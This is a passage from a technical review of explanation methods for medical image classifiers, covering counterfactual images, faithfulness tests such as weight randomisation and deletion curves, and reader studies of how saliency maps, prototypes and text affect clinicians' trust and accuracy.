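For the invented lesion, the rule might be "if number 41 is above 0.7 and number 198 is below −0.2, then melanoma". Numbers 41 and 198 are positions in the latent code, and no clinician can interpret them. The version of ABELE for skin lesions uses 256 such numbers. It uses the tree only to choose which images to generate, and it shows the reader only the images and the mask, not the rules.

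The value of the mask at pixel i is

$$s_i=\operatorname*{median}_{e\in E}\,(x_i-e_i)$$

where E is the set of exemplars, and xᵢ and eᵢ are the values of that pixel in the original and in an exemplar. Suppose a dark pixel on the ruler mark has a value of 0.20, and the same pixel in three exemplars has values of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.22. The differences are −0.50, −0.48 and −0.02, so the mask shows −0.48. Guidotti and colleagues interpret a large difference as something that can vary without changing the label, and a value near zero as something that has to stay.

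The first interpretation is correct for the ruler mark, since the lesion is still labelled melanoma without it, but the mask would hide the fact that the mark raises the probability. The second is less safe. Plain skin that looks the same in every exemplar also gets a value near zero, even if the classifier ignores it. The interface for skin lesions goes further and presents the two colours of the mask as evidence for and against the label, which the formula doesn't measure. (On tests that delete or restore pixels in order of importance, ABELE's masks nevertheless scored better than LIME's.)

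A counter-exemplar from ABELE may differ from the original image by more than is needed to change its class. The skin version looks for an image whose code is close to the original's but which the classifier confidently puts in another class. An image confidently classified as a harmless mole may differ from the patient's lesion in colour, outline and texture together. Guidotti and colleagues partly address this by morphing the original into the counter-exemplar, moving between their codes in small steps. In their tests on handwritten digits, a nine stayed a nine while the top of its loop was closed and became a four when a gap appeared. A dermatologist could similarly look for the change at which a lesion switches class.

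Those first tests used images of at most 32 × 32 pixels and involved no human readers. Skin lesions were much harder, and a standard autoencoder of this type kept producing the same few images, a problem called mode collapse. The group that adapted ABELE, which included Guidotti, solved this largely by training on tiny images first and adding layers until the network could handle 224 × 224 pixels. The reconstruction error was still about three times as high for the rarest type of lesion (0.24) as for the most common (0.08). Counter-exemplars may therefore be least reliable for the lesions that dermatologists have seen least often.

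### What 156 people made of ABELE's images

The same group tested the skin version in an online survey with 156 participants, about 40 of whom had studied medicine or dermatology. In each of ten cases, participants first saw an unlabelled lesion with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars, and sorted it into one of two classes. They then rated, from 0 to 100, their confidence in the classifier's diagnosis of a second, labelled lesion, before and after seeing the explanation.

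| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct sorting, medical training | 91.3% |
| Correct sorting, other participants | 78.7% |
| Mean confidence before the explanation | 67.7% |
| Mean confidence after the explanation | 77.1% |

No participants sorted the lesions without an explanation, so the sorting results don't show whether the explanations helped. Guessing would give 50%, but people with medical training might have reached 91% from the photographs alone. Even if the images helped, participants may have matched the lesion to the pictures it most resembled, which requires no understanding of the classifier.

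The rise in confidence is harder to defend. For the sixth case, the researchers deliberately chose a lesion that the classifier had misclassified. Participants were rightly suspicious at first, with a mean confidence of 53.1%, the lowest of the ten cases. The explanation then raised their confidence by 21.95%, more than in any correctly classified case. ABELE had generated convincing examples of the wrong diagnosis, as it would for any label the classifier gives. In a clinical tool, this effect could lead to overreliance. A control group that saw exemplars from an unrelated case would have shown whether any set of realistic pictures has the same effect.

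Among participants with medical training, mean confidence fell from 78.0% over the first five cases to 56.2% on the case with the wrong diagnosis, then averaged 64.0% over the last four. The researchers interpret this as a loss of trust after bad advice. That is plausible, but nobody told the participants which diagnosis was wrong, and the last four lesions may have been harder to judge.

Both groups rated exemplars as more helpful than counter-exemplars. The researchers suggest that this is because the classifier distinguishes eight types of lesion. A counter-exemplar rules out only one of the seven alternatives, while an exemplar shows what the predicted type looks like. A counter-exemplar might be more useful to a dermatologist who has already narrowed the choice to two diagnoses. The ratings also depend on which alternative the software picks. A counter-exemplar of a vascular lesion doesn't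 help a dermatologist who is wondering whether the lesion is a harmless mole.

### Whether radiologists find the images realistic

In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026) removed lesions from mammograms by using a diffusion model to fill the marked area with healthy tissue. A radiologist with more than 35 years' experience rated 70 edited and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which were which. Both kinds mostly scored 2 or 3 on a five-point realism scale, with the edited ones slightly lower. The tissue inside the marked box mostly scored 3 or 4 for looking healthy, and the real images again scored slightly higher.

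The low scores for real mammograms make the result less reassuring, because edited images can match doubtful-looking real ones without being convincing. The radiologist complained of low contrast and incomplete views of the breast in the original collection. Better source images would make the test stricter.

Six radiologists rated another 100 edited mammograms, with two or three ratings for each. The larger the area the model had to fill, the less realistic the result tended to be. Images of dense breasts received the best ratings, possibly because they were more common in the training data. A team that commissions a realism check should therefore report the results by size and type of finding, since an average can hide the cases where the generator fails.

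Large edits can look wrong, and the generator may not change small findings at all. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, used an autoencoder to exaggerate or reduce findings on chest X-rays. They found the direction in the latent space (the concept vector) that best separated images with a finding from images without it, then moved each patient's code along it. The table shows how much the changed area overlaps with boxes drawn around the finding, from 0 (no overlap) to 1. The concept vectors are averages from one of the two X-ray collections they used.

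| Finding | Latent Shift | Concept vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.286 | 0.363 |
| Fluid around the lung | 0.143 | 0.050 |
| Mass | 0.141 | 0.064 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.096 | 0.039 |
| Nodule | 0.009 | 0.0004 |

For small findings, the counterfactual images often showed no meaningful change. The autoencoder may not reproduce small features well enough to alter them. A single direction in the latent space may also be unable to describe a nodule, which can be anywhere in the lungs, while an enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place. Latent Shift computes a new direction for every patient and still almost missed the nodules, which suggests the autoencoder is at least part of the problem. A radiologist looking for an early cancer should not take an unchanged nodule in a counterfactual as a sign that the classifier ignored it.

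Realistic images can also change features unrelated to the finding. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (Min, You and colleagues, 2026) shows that when older methods added fluid in the lungs to a chest X-ray, other networks estimated a different race or a very different age for the patient. Such changes are nearly impossible for a radiologist to see. Min and colleagues limit the edit to the part of the image where the finding usually occurs. Their model scored 97.7 out of 100 for preserving the patient's race, compared with 80.3 for the best older method. It still scored 96.2 without the limit, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as training on carefully aligned pairs of X-rays from the same patient.

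Limiting the edit can also hide a shortcut. If the software can alter only the invented lesion, no counterfactual can remove the ruler mark on the skin beside it, so the counterfactuals would not reveal that the classifier relies on the mark.

### A change in the classifier's answer or a change in the disease

Counterfactual images serve two purposes, which Kelly and colleagues call auditing and the simulation of disease. A viewer can't tell from the picture alone which purpose it serves.

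| | Auditing the classifier | Simulating the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What would make this classifier change its answer? | What would this patient's image look like without the disease? |
| Must the image look realistic? | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Essential check | Rerun the classifier on the new image | Ask clinicians, and compare with real scans of disease developing or clearing |
| Example | Kelly and colleagues' brain scans | Garcia and colleagues' mammograms |

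Garcia and colleagues made their images as extra training data. They did not use a classifier to guide the edits, and they chose not to compare a classifier's predictions before and after each edit. Their radiologists' ratings are therefore evidence that a diffusion model can generate healthy breast tissue, but not that the images explain any classifier. There is likewise no evidence that Maksudov and colleagues' concept vectors explain a classifier, since the vectors come from the autoencoder and the dataset's labels.

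*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) criticises classifier-guided methods because their edits can follow the classifier's shortcuts instead of real differences between sick and healthy patients. Its alternative learns those differences from the images without using the classifier. That is a sensible choice for showing students what a disease looks like. But for a dermatologist who wants to know why the classifier labelled a lesion as melanoma, an edit that follows the shortcut is the right answer, even if it looks odd.

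Even when the classifier guides the edits, not every edit is meaningful. Many different changes can lower the same probability, and *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* (Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues, 2022) warns that these can include irrelevant ones, particularly when the classifier's probabilities don't match how often it is right. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) reports that generators used to make counterfactuals plausible often lead to explanations that don't match the classifier's logic.

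A team can check an edit by undoing it one part at a time. Suppose a generator makes a "harmless" version of the invented lesion by removing both the veil and the ruler mark, which lowers the probability of melanoma to 0.30. Putting back only the ruler mark raises it to 0.40, and the label stays "not melanoma". Putting back only the veil raises it to 0.80, and the label returns to melanoma. Removing the veil flipped the label, so the interface should show the version that removes the veil and keeps the ruler mark. The caption should describe the image as a test of the classifier, because the test does not show that a real melanoma would become harmless if its veil faded.

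## Test whether the explanation is faithful to the classifier

A team should test an explanation against the classifier before any clinician sees it, because a wrong explanation can look fine on a screen. For example, a mask may leave out the ruler mark that the classifier relied on, or a counterfactual may not flip the label. The tests need only the model, some images and computing time. They can catch wrong explanations, but an explanation that passes all of them may still be wrong.

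### Randomise the weights

If an explanation depends on what the classifier has learned, wrecking the classifier should change the explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Make masks for a set of images with the trained classifier.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and make the masks again.
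3. Do the same to the layer before it, and so on, until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new set of masks is to the original set.

A technique passes if its masks stop resembling the originals. There is no standard cut-off, but the similarity between masks for two different patients is a reasonable baseline for "no resemblance".

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. The masks from the two failed methods hardly changed even when all of the network's weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier.

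The signed pixel scores from integrated gradients lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But the masks still looked similar, and the outline of the bird in one photograph survived several rounds of randomisation. The formula multiplies each gradient by a pixel difference, so the picture stays visible in the mask regardless of what the network has learned. A single-colour overlay hides the signs, which were the only part that responded properly. A team should therefore run the test on the mask as the clinician will see it.

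A second version of the test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains another network until it has memorised the wrong labels. If the masks from the two networks match, they can't show how images relate to diagnoses. This version takes more computation because it needs a full training run.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of images can decide the result. It used pictures with several objects, and trained one network to name a shape and another to name a digit in the same picture. On these pictures, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did. The paper agrees that nobody should use a technique that ignores the model, but concludes that this test gives no reason to prefer either guided backpropagation or plain gradients.

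The objection matters for dermatology, where most photographs show one lesion in the middle. A fairer test would be to train one network to diagnose the lesion and another to detect ruler marks, then run both on photographs that show a lesion and a ruler. The two masks should differ, and the ruler detector's mask should highlight the ruler.

### Delete and insert regions

The deletion test checks whether the regions that an explanation ranks highest really matter most to the classifier:

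1. Rank the regions by the importance the explanation gives them.
2. Remove the top region, rerun the classifier and record the probability.
3. Continue down the ranking until nothing is left.
4. Compute the mean area under the resulting curve.

With n regions, and p_k as the probability after k removals, the area is

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}$$

A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a lower area is better. For the invented lesion, the results are:

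| Order of removal | Probabilities | Area |
|---|---|---|
| V, N, R (veil first) | 0.90, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.37 |
| R, N, V (ruler mark first) | 0.90, 0.80, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Average of all six orders | | 0.47 |

Random guessing would score the average of the six orders. To pass, an explanation should score clearly below random orders over many images.

Insertion starts with nothing visible and adds the most important regions first, so a higher area is better. Adding the veil, the network and the ruler mark in turn raises the score from 0.10 to 0.40, 0.80 and then 0.90, which gives an area of 0.57. Insertion tests whether the top-ranked regions are enough for the classifier's prediction, while deletion tests whether they are necessary.

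Both tests use only the ranking. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values all rank the veil first and the ruler mark last, so all three score 0.37 on deletion, although they assign different values. A mask that left the ruler mark blank would also score 0.37. To catch that omission, the team should cover everything the mask leaves blank and check that the probability barely changes. Here it falls from 0.90 to 0.80, so the mask fails.

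The group that adapted ABELE to skin lesions ran deletion and insertion on 200 images:

| Technique | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.736 | 0.417 |
| LORE | 0.711 | 0.471 |
| ABELE | 0.461 | 0.748 |

ABELE's lead is large, but some of it may come from the pattern of pixels removed rather than from faithfulness. LIME and LORE score whole segments of the image, while ABELE scores single pixels. Removing scattered pixels from a lesion may disturb a classifier more than removing the same number in one block. A team repeating the comparison should add random pixel removal as a fourth method, to measure how much of the lead comes from this scattering.

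### When the deletion itself disturbs the classifier

As with occlusion, the probability may fall because the gaps are unfamiliar to the classifier rather than because the evidence has been removed. Suppose the first black patch lowers the melanoma probability from 0.90 to 0.15, and the next two lower it to 0.12 and 0.10, wherever the patches are placed. Every ranking then scores 0.26. This looks better than the 0.37 of the best ranking in the undisturbed test, but the test no longer distinguishes a good explanation from a random one.

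Something similar happened in a breast MRI study, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026). Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen explained a vision transformer, a type of network that divides each image into patches and computes how they relate to one another. They ran deletion on 116 test scans, using four ways of removing a patch. The table shows some of the areas.

| Source of the ranking | Black | White | Scan's own darkest value | Attention masking |
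|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient attention rollout follows the connections between patches through the layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM. When patches were replaced with black, none of the techniques ranked patches clearly better than a random order. Black was outside the test scans' intensity range, so the black patches probably disrupted the network wherever they fell. The differences between techniques became obvious with attention masking, which drops a patch from the network's computation without covering it.

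Attention masking works only with transformers. Filling patches with the scan's darkest value works with any network and separated the techniques almost as well. In skin images, however, a dark patch could look like pigment, so filling patches with healthy skin would be safer.

The rankings also depended on what each map explained. Grad-CAM scored 0.336 when it explained one class, but 0.475 when Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over all three classes. Comparing a class-specific map with a general one therefore puts the general one at a disadvantage. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and the techniques might rank differently on a more accurate one.

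*Back to the Baseline* (2025) supports the worry about fillings. It tried nine of them on 6,000 explanations and concluded that deletion depends too much on the filling to be reliable. Insertion was steadier, though less so on a vision transformer than on a convolutional network. Results can also change with the task. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) concluded that Grad-CAM beats gradient attention rollout on blood cell and breast ultrasound images, whereas the two tied in the breast MRI study.

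One remedy, which Poolpol and colleagues attribute to Hooker and colleagues, is to retrain the classifier on images with the important parts removed, so that it is used to seeing gaps. But this tests a different network from the one the hospital uses. A more practical approach is to repeat the deletion test with two or three ways of filling the gaps, include a random deletion order each time for comparison, and trust only the differences that hold for every filling. Scores from papers that used different fillings or classifiers aren't comparable.

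### Repeat under noise and after retraining

Two photographs of the same lesion, taken a second apart, should get much the same explanation. The stability test imitates this:

1. Add a little noise to the image, or rotate or brighten it slightly.
2. Rerun the classifier and set the case aside if the label has changed.
3. Compute the explanation again and compare the two rankings of the regions.

A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

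$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where dᵢ is the number of places by which region i has moved. A value of 1 means the same order, and values near 0 mean no relationship. If noise made the irregular network and the ruler mark swap places in the invented lesion, ρ would be 0.5. The team has to set its own pass mark, ideally from the variation between repeat photographs of real patients.

SHAP's stability seems to vary widely between specialties. Singh, Hathaway and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Post hoc Explanations*, pooled results from 67 studies. With noise at 10% of the maximum image intensity, SHAP's rank correlation was 0.89 in radiology but 0.42 in ophthalmology. They suggest that the high contrast of X-rays keeps the ranking stable, while small disturbances easily change scores that depend on the retina's fine vessels.

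These figures are a reason to test SHAP on the team's own images. They shouldn't be treated as fixed for each specialty, because the pooled studies differed greatly from one another. The paper is also inconsistent about a related measure, giving LIME's fidelity as 0.81 in its main results but only 30–40% later on.

Step 2 of the procedure is especially important because a faithful explanation should change if noise changes the classifier's answer. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* keeps only the cases where the prediction stays the same, because other stability measures don't distinguish a fragile explanation from a sensitive model.

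Stability alone does not show that an explanation is faithful. An identical mask for every patient would be perfectly stable but would give the dermatologist no information about the classifier. A technique has to produce nearly the same explanation when the image barely changes, and a different one when the classifier's weights are randomized.

The team should also retrain the classifier from a different random start and compare the explanations wherever both versions give the same label. A difference is harder to interpret in this test, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis in different ways and both explanations may be faithful. But if the explanations differ, evidence about one version doesn't carry over to the next, so the team should repeat all the faithfulness tests after every update.

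### Check rules and counterfactuals against the classifier

The equivalent test for a decision rule is whether it agrees with the classifier on fresh cases that played no part in extracting the rule. LORE's high agreement scores don't count because they came from the same artificial cases that shaped its trees. The team labels each fresh case with both the rule and the classifier, then measures agreement separately for cases that meet the rule's conditions and cases that don't. A rule passes if it gives the patient's own case the classifier's label and matches the classifier on the fresh cases clearly more often than always guessing the most common label would.

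The sample has to be large enough to include cases where the explanation fails. The rule "melanoma if V and N" fails on only one of the eight combinations. If 2% of photographs have that combination, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none, and the rule would appear perfect. The team would need about 150 photographs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. It is quicker to look for such photographs deliberately, or to make some by editing.

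The test is simpler for a counterfactual image, which passes if the original classifier gives it a different label. The label must come from that classifier, not from a second classifier or simplified copy that helped to make the image. The team should test the file that the clinician will open, because resizing, compression or rounding can push a probability of 0.49 back above 0.5. It should also report how often the software failed to find a counterfactual.

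Random edits of the same size are a useful control here too. If they flip the label as often, the classifier is unstable near this image, and the counterfactual isn't evidence that the features it changed matter more than others.

### Why a radiologist's outline can't settle the question

An expert would draw the same outline for a good network, a bad one or one with random weights, so how well an explanation matches that outline measures only the explanation's plausibility.

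Suppose the veil and the irregular network cover 90 small squares of the invented photograph and the ruler mark covers 10. A dermatologist outlines the 90. A mask that shades only those squares scores 1.00 for overlap, which is the shared area divided by the combined area. A mask that also shades the ruler mark scores 0.90. The mask that leaves out the ruler mark, the classifier's shortcut, therefore gets the higher score.

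Real masks show a similar gap. In one malignant case from the breast MRI study, all the class-specific techniques marked the lesion, but their average deletion scores differed considerably.

### The FDA researchers' framework

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) proposes organizing tests like these under four criteria, to be assessed in order, and includes a scorecard for reporting the results. The researchers, from the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, applied the first three criteria to heatmaps for 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion.

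| Criterion | What it asks | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do similar images get similar explanations? | Lower radiation doses and rotated images |
| Plausibility | Does the explanation match the known answer? | Overlap with the lesion's true position |
| Fidelity (faithfulness) | Does it reflect how the model works? | Randomised layers, and covering the hottest part of the heatmap |
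| Usefulness | Does it help clinicians with the task? | Not tested, as it needs a reader study |

Synthetic images are useful here because researchers know exactly where each lesion is and can vary the radiation dose without exposing anyone to it.

The study compared two methods related to Grad-CAM. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network one at a time and records the effect, while Eigen CAM extracts the dominant pattern in the network's feature maps. Both sets of heatmaps fluctuated with dose and rotation, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM matched the lesions more closely and had higher fidelity. Covering the region it marked reduced the model's accuracy, but covering Eigen CAM's region did not.

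One of the study's illustrations is less convincing because it presents a heatmap as more faithful when the heatmap changed a lot after its hottest region was covered, even though the prediction stayed the same. In a deletion test, an unchanged prediction counts against the heatmap, since the detector evidently didn't need that region. Lago and colleagues acknowledge that their fidelity measure depends on assumptions, because altering an image or a network can reduce accuracy for several reasons.

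The order of the criteria is a bigger problem. An explanation must meet the plausibility criterion before anyone assesses its fidelity, which saves effort but can discard the most valuable explanations. The paper describes a heatmap that highlights patient information in the background of a scan. It would score badly on plausibility but correctly reveal a flaw in the classifier. A team can keep the four criteria and the scorecard, but it should test fidelity first and report plausibility without using it as a filter.

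The framework sets no pass marks and leaves developers to justify their own for each task. It is not FDA policy, so meeting it doesn't mean regulatory approval.

### A benchmark across ten medical datasets

Published rankings could in principle save a team some of this work. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 saliency techniques on ten medical image datasets and three networks. The networks were ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), ViT-Base (a vision transformer) and CLIP (a transformer originally trained to match images with captions).

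They used six measures, including deletion, insertion and sensitivity, which is the largest change in the mask under slight noise. Another, infidelity, tests the scores as predictions:

$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{e}\Big[\big(e^{\top}g-(f(x)-f(x-e))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here e is random noise, g is the list of pixel scores and f is the classifier's output. The first term is the change predicted from the scores when the software subtracts the noise, and the second is the actual change. For the two remaining measures, the software restores parts of a blurred image and tracks how well the classifier recovers.

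The table shows the technique with the best average rank for each kind of image, where 1 would mean first on every measure.

| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Guided backpropagation (4.17) | Guided backpropagation (3.83) | Occlusion (2.83) |
| CT | Plain gradients and Blur IG (4.83) | Grad-CAM (4.00) | Grad-CAM (4.22) |
| Eye | SmoothGrad (2.33) | Grad-CAM (2.67) | Integrated gradients (4.08) |
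| Microscopy | Plain gradients and SmoothGrad (4.17) | Grad-CAM (3.06) | Occlusion (4.44) |
| Ultrasound | Plain gradients (3.83) | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad (3.67) | Occlusion (4.00) |

Blur IG is a version of integrated gradients that starts from a blurred image. No technique won in every test, and most of the winning averages are far from 1, so even the winners did poorly on some measures. A technique's results for faithfulness and stability often differed. On everyday photographs with ViT-Base, Grad-CAM tied for first place with a combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, but its sensitivity was 0.40, compared with 0.15 for the combination.

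The skin results show why a team shouldn't simply pick the benchmark's winner. Guided backpropagation came first on two of the networks, although it failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, which the benchmark didn't include. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* also gives a different winner for skin on ResNet-50, with occlusion at 3.83 and guided backpropagation at 5.00. In that comparison, two of the six measures match each other for every technique, so the average counts the same result twice.

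On skin images with ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.351, while the other ten techniques scored between 0.081 and 0.119. The scores varied a lot between images, and the researchers had enlarged many of the benchmark's images from low resolution. Still, a dermatology team that plans to use Grad-CAM because clinicians know it has good reason to run the deletion test on its own classifier first.

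Kowsar and colleagues tested only images the networks had classified correctly. Clinicians seem to want explanations most when they suspect the AI is wrong, so a team should run the same tests separately on images its classifier gets wrong.

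## Compare the formats with expert readers

A faithful explanation may fail to improve a clinician's diagnosis, or may lead her to accept advice she should have rejected. To check its effect, a team needs a reader study, in which clinicians diagnose images under different conditions and the team compares their answers with a confirmed diagnosis. Such studies are scarce. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a systematic review of 37 studies that applied explanation techniques to skin cancer images, only three of which tested how the explanations affected human performance or confidence.

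### Separate the explanation from the advice

If one group reads alone and another sees both the AI's diagnosis and an explanation, the study can't show whether the diagnosis or the explanation helped. In Chanda and colleagues' first melanoma study, readers gained 7 points when they saw both, but the diagnosis alone had produced about 6 of those points.

A study therefore needs a condition in which readers see the advice without the explanation. Everything else should stay the same, including the cases, the diagnosis and the displayed probability. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* also recommends adding a condition that shows the AI's uncertainty along with the explanation, and recording every time a clinician overrides the AI.

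The study should also include cases where the classifier's advice is wrong and report readers' accuracy on them separately. Suppose a team tests a saliency mask with dermatologists, using a classifier that is right 80% of the time. The results below are invented.

| Condition | Accuracy when the AI is right | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 75% | 60% | 72.0% |
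| Advice alone | 88% | 40% | 78.4% |
| Advice and mask | 92% | 30% | 79.6% |

Overall, the mask adds 1.2 points to what the advice achieves alone, which looks like a small benefit. The other two columns show that it adds 4 points when the AI is right and costs 10 when the AI is wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, g the gain on those cases and h the loss on the others, the net effect of the mask is

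$$\Delta = p\,g-(1-p)\,h$$

This is zero at

$$p^*=\frac{h}{g+h}$$

The break-even point here is 10/14, or 71%. If the classifier's accuracy fell below that at another hospital, the mask would do more harm than good. The formula treats all errors as equally serious, so it needs weights if a missed melanoma matters more than an unnecessary biopsy.

Studies usually run short of cases in which the classifier's advice is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 30% to 20%, a study needs about 290 readings with wrong advice in each condition. If every dermatologist reads ten such cases, each condition needs 29 dermatologists, and more in practice, because readings by the same person tend to be similar. A classifier that is right 90% of the time makes only ten errors in 100 cases, so the team has to include extra errors and then weight the results back to the real error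 rate. If it includes too many, readers will stop taking the advice seriously.

The errors shown to readers should be ones the classifier actually made, with the explanations the software produced for them, because an invented error with a carefully drawn explanation tests a situation that may never arise. Some of the errors should come from shortcuts, such as relying on ruler marks.

Testing every reader in every condition requires fewer people than assigning each reader to one, but the order of conditions has to vary between readers. Otherwise the effect of practice can be mistaken for an effect of the explanations, as it could in Nicolson and colleagues' study of fetal age, where the explanations always came last.

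Finally, the software should record how long the reader takes to answer after seeing the advice. A shorter time is welcome when the advice is right, but it may mean that the reader didn't check when the advice is wrong.

### Boxes against prototype images

A randomised experiment in 2022 tested two explanation formats on 220 US physicians reading chest X-rays. One group saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led the AI to its diagnosis. The other saw a prototype, an example X-ray of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the patient's X-ray. Of the participants, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters of the participants were residents, so most of the radiologists, the "task experts", were probably still in training.

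A panel of radiologists wrote the advice, and three radiologists made the boxes and chose the prototypes to imitate a high-performing AI. The study used no classifier. Each physician read eight cases, six with correct advice and two with incorrect advice.

| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with prototypes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% | 7.5 points |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% | −2.5 points |
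| Right 75% of the time | 75.5% | 70.5% | 5.0 points |

The first difference was significant and the second was not. If both estimates are taken at face value, boxes lead to more correct diagnoses overall whenever the AI is right more than 25% of the time, so they would be the better choice with any classifier good enough to use. In 1,000 cases, if the AI is right 75% of the time, boxes would produce about 56 more correct diagnoses where it was right and six fewer where it was wrong. The extra errors would have to be nine times as serious as the errors avoided to cancel the benefit.

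The break-even point is much less certain than that calculation suggests. The published standard errors for the wrong-advice figures are about 1 point, but they appear to be based on all 1,735 readings in the experiment. Only 191 readings with boxes and 238 with prototypes had wrong advice. With those counts, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. If boxes were 11 points worse, the break-even point would be 59%. That is still below the 75% in the experiment, but a classifier could fall below 59% on a difficult group of patients.

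Two X-rays account for about half of boxes' advantage over prototypes when the advice was correct. With boxes, 97% of physicians identified a hiatus hernia and 64% a rib fracture, compared with 80% and 46% with prototypes. Without these two cases, the figures for correct advice are 96.6% with boxes and 92.9% with prototypes. The difference makes sense for the fracture at least, since a box marks the broken rib, while a prototype shows another patient's rib. Boxes may not have this advantage for a skin lesion that fills the middle of the photograph.

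The experiment had no group that received advice alone, so it can't show whether the boxes helped readers or the prototypes hindered them. Gaube and colleagues included advice without annotations in their earlier chest X-ray experiment, where the benefit of marking the region was clear only for non-radiologists.

When the AI's advice was correct, radiologists and other physicians also responded differently to its stated confidence. Radiologists did significantly better with boxes than with prototypes only when confidence was low (65–79%), and the other physicians did so only when it was high (80–94%). Radiologists may have distrusted unconvincing prototypes shown with low confidence, while the other physicians may have been swayed by precise boxes shown with high confidence. The study can't separate the effect of the percentage from that of the explanation, because low-confidence cases also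 had looser boxes and subtler prototypes.

Physicians spent roughly 19 seconds on the advice when it came with boxes, compared with 23 when it didn't. They also agreed with it faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. A questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect, because the two groups didn't differ significantly in how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses.

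### Text against heatmaps

Language models can now write a plausible reason for almost any diagnosis, so text is an obvious alternative to the heatmap. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024) compared advice alone with advice explained by text, a saliency map or both. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 cases, 20 in each condition, in random order.

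Unlike the boxes, these explanations came from a working model. Grad-CAM produced the maps, and a language component trained on radiology reports wrote a short justification of the predicted finding. The researchers selected cases so that the advice was right 70% of the time, which gave them enough errors to study without making the AI seem useless.

Three radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct. This rating is separate from whether the advice was right, because an AI can wrongly suggest bleeding in the lungs and support it with a largely accurate description of the X-ray. It is also separate from faithfulness, since an accurate description may have played no part in the prediction.

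Over all cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. When the advice was wrong, however, participants were less accurate with text than with saliency maps (by 6.2 points) or the combination (by 7.3 points). Explanations were most dangerous when they supported wrong advice with mostly correct information. With text of this kind, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation.

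The combination did best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, meaning a good explanation of right advice or a poor explanation of wrong advice. In those cases, accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with advice alone and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. In the mismatched cases, the combination lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, a drop that could be due to chance, and across all cases it had no advantage. Nobody in a clinic knows in advance which cases will match, so Kayser and colleagues' conclusion that the combination is the most useful format is too strong for a team choosing a display.

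Participants' preferences were a poor guide to these results:

| Format | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Text and saliency map | 2.05 | 43.1 |
| Advice alone | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Saliency map | 3.11 | 39.6 |

Expert readers thought the model with saliency maps was on average 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both were equally accurate by design. Combining maps and text also added seven seconds per case, or about 12 minutes over 100 X-rays, which is a lot of time for a format with no clear overall benefit.

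Heatmaps may have been unpopular partly because they often mark the wrong place. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, tested Grad-CAM heatmaps with 12 UK reporting radiographers, who have postgraduate training in writing diagnoses from X-rays. Each radiographer looked at 18 examinations of the hand, arm or shoulder, seeing the images first, then the heatmaps, then the AI's verdict of normal or abnormal.

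The radiographers' consensus agreed with the AI's verdict on 26 of 30 examinations. But on abnormal examinations, individual radiographers disagreed with the location on the heatmap 45.8% of the time and fully agreed with it only 22.2% of the time. The more they agreed with a heatmap, the more they trusted the AI, while agreement with the verdict was less closely related to trust. In only 0.7% of responses would a radiographer have changed a diagnosis because of the AI.

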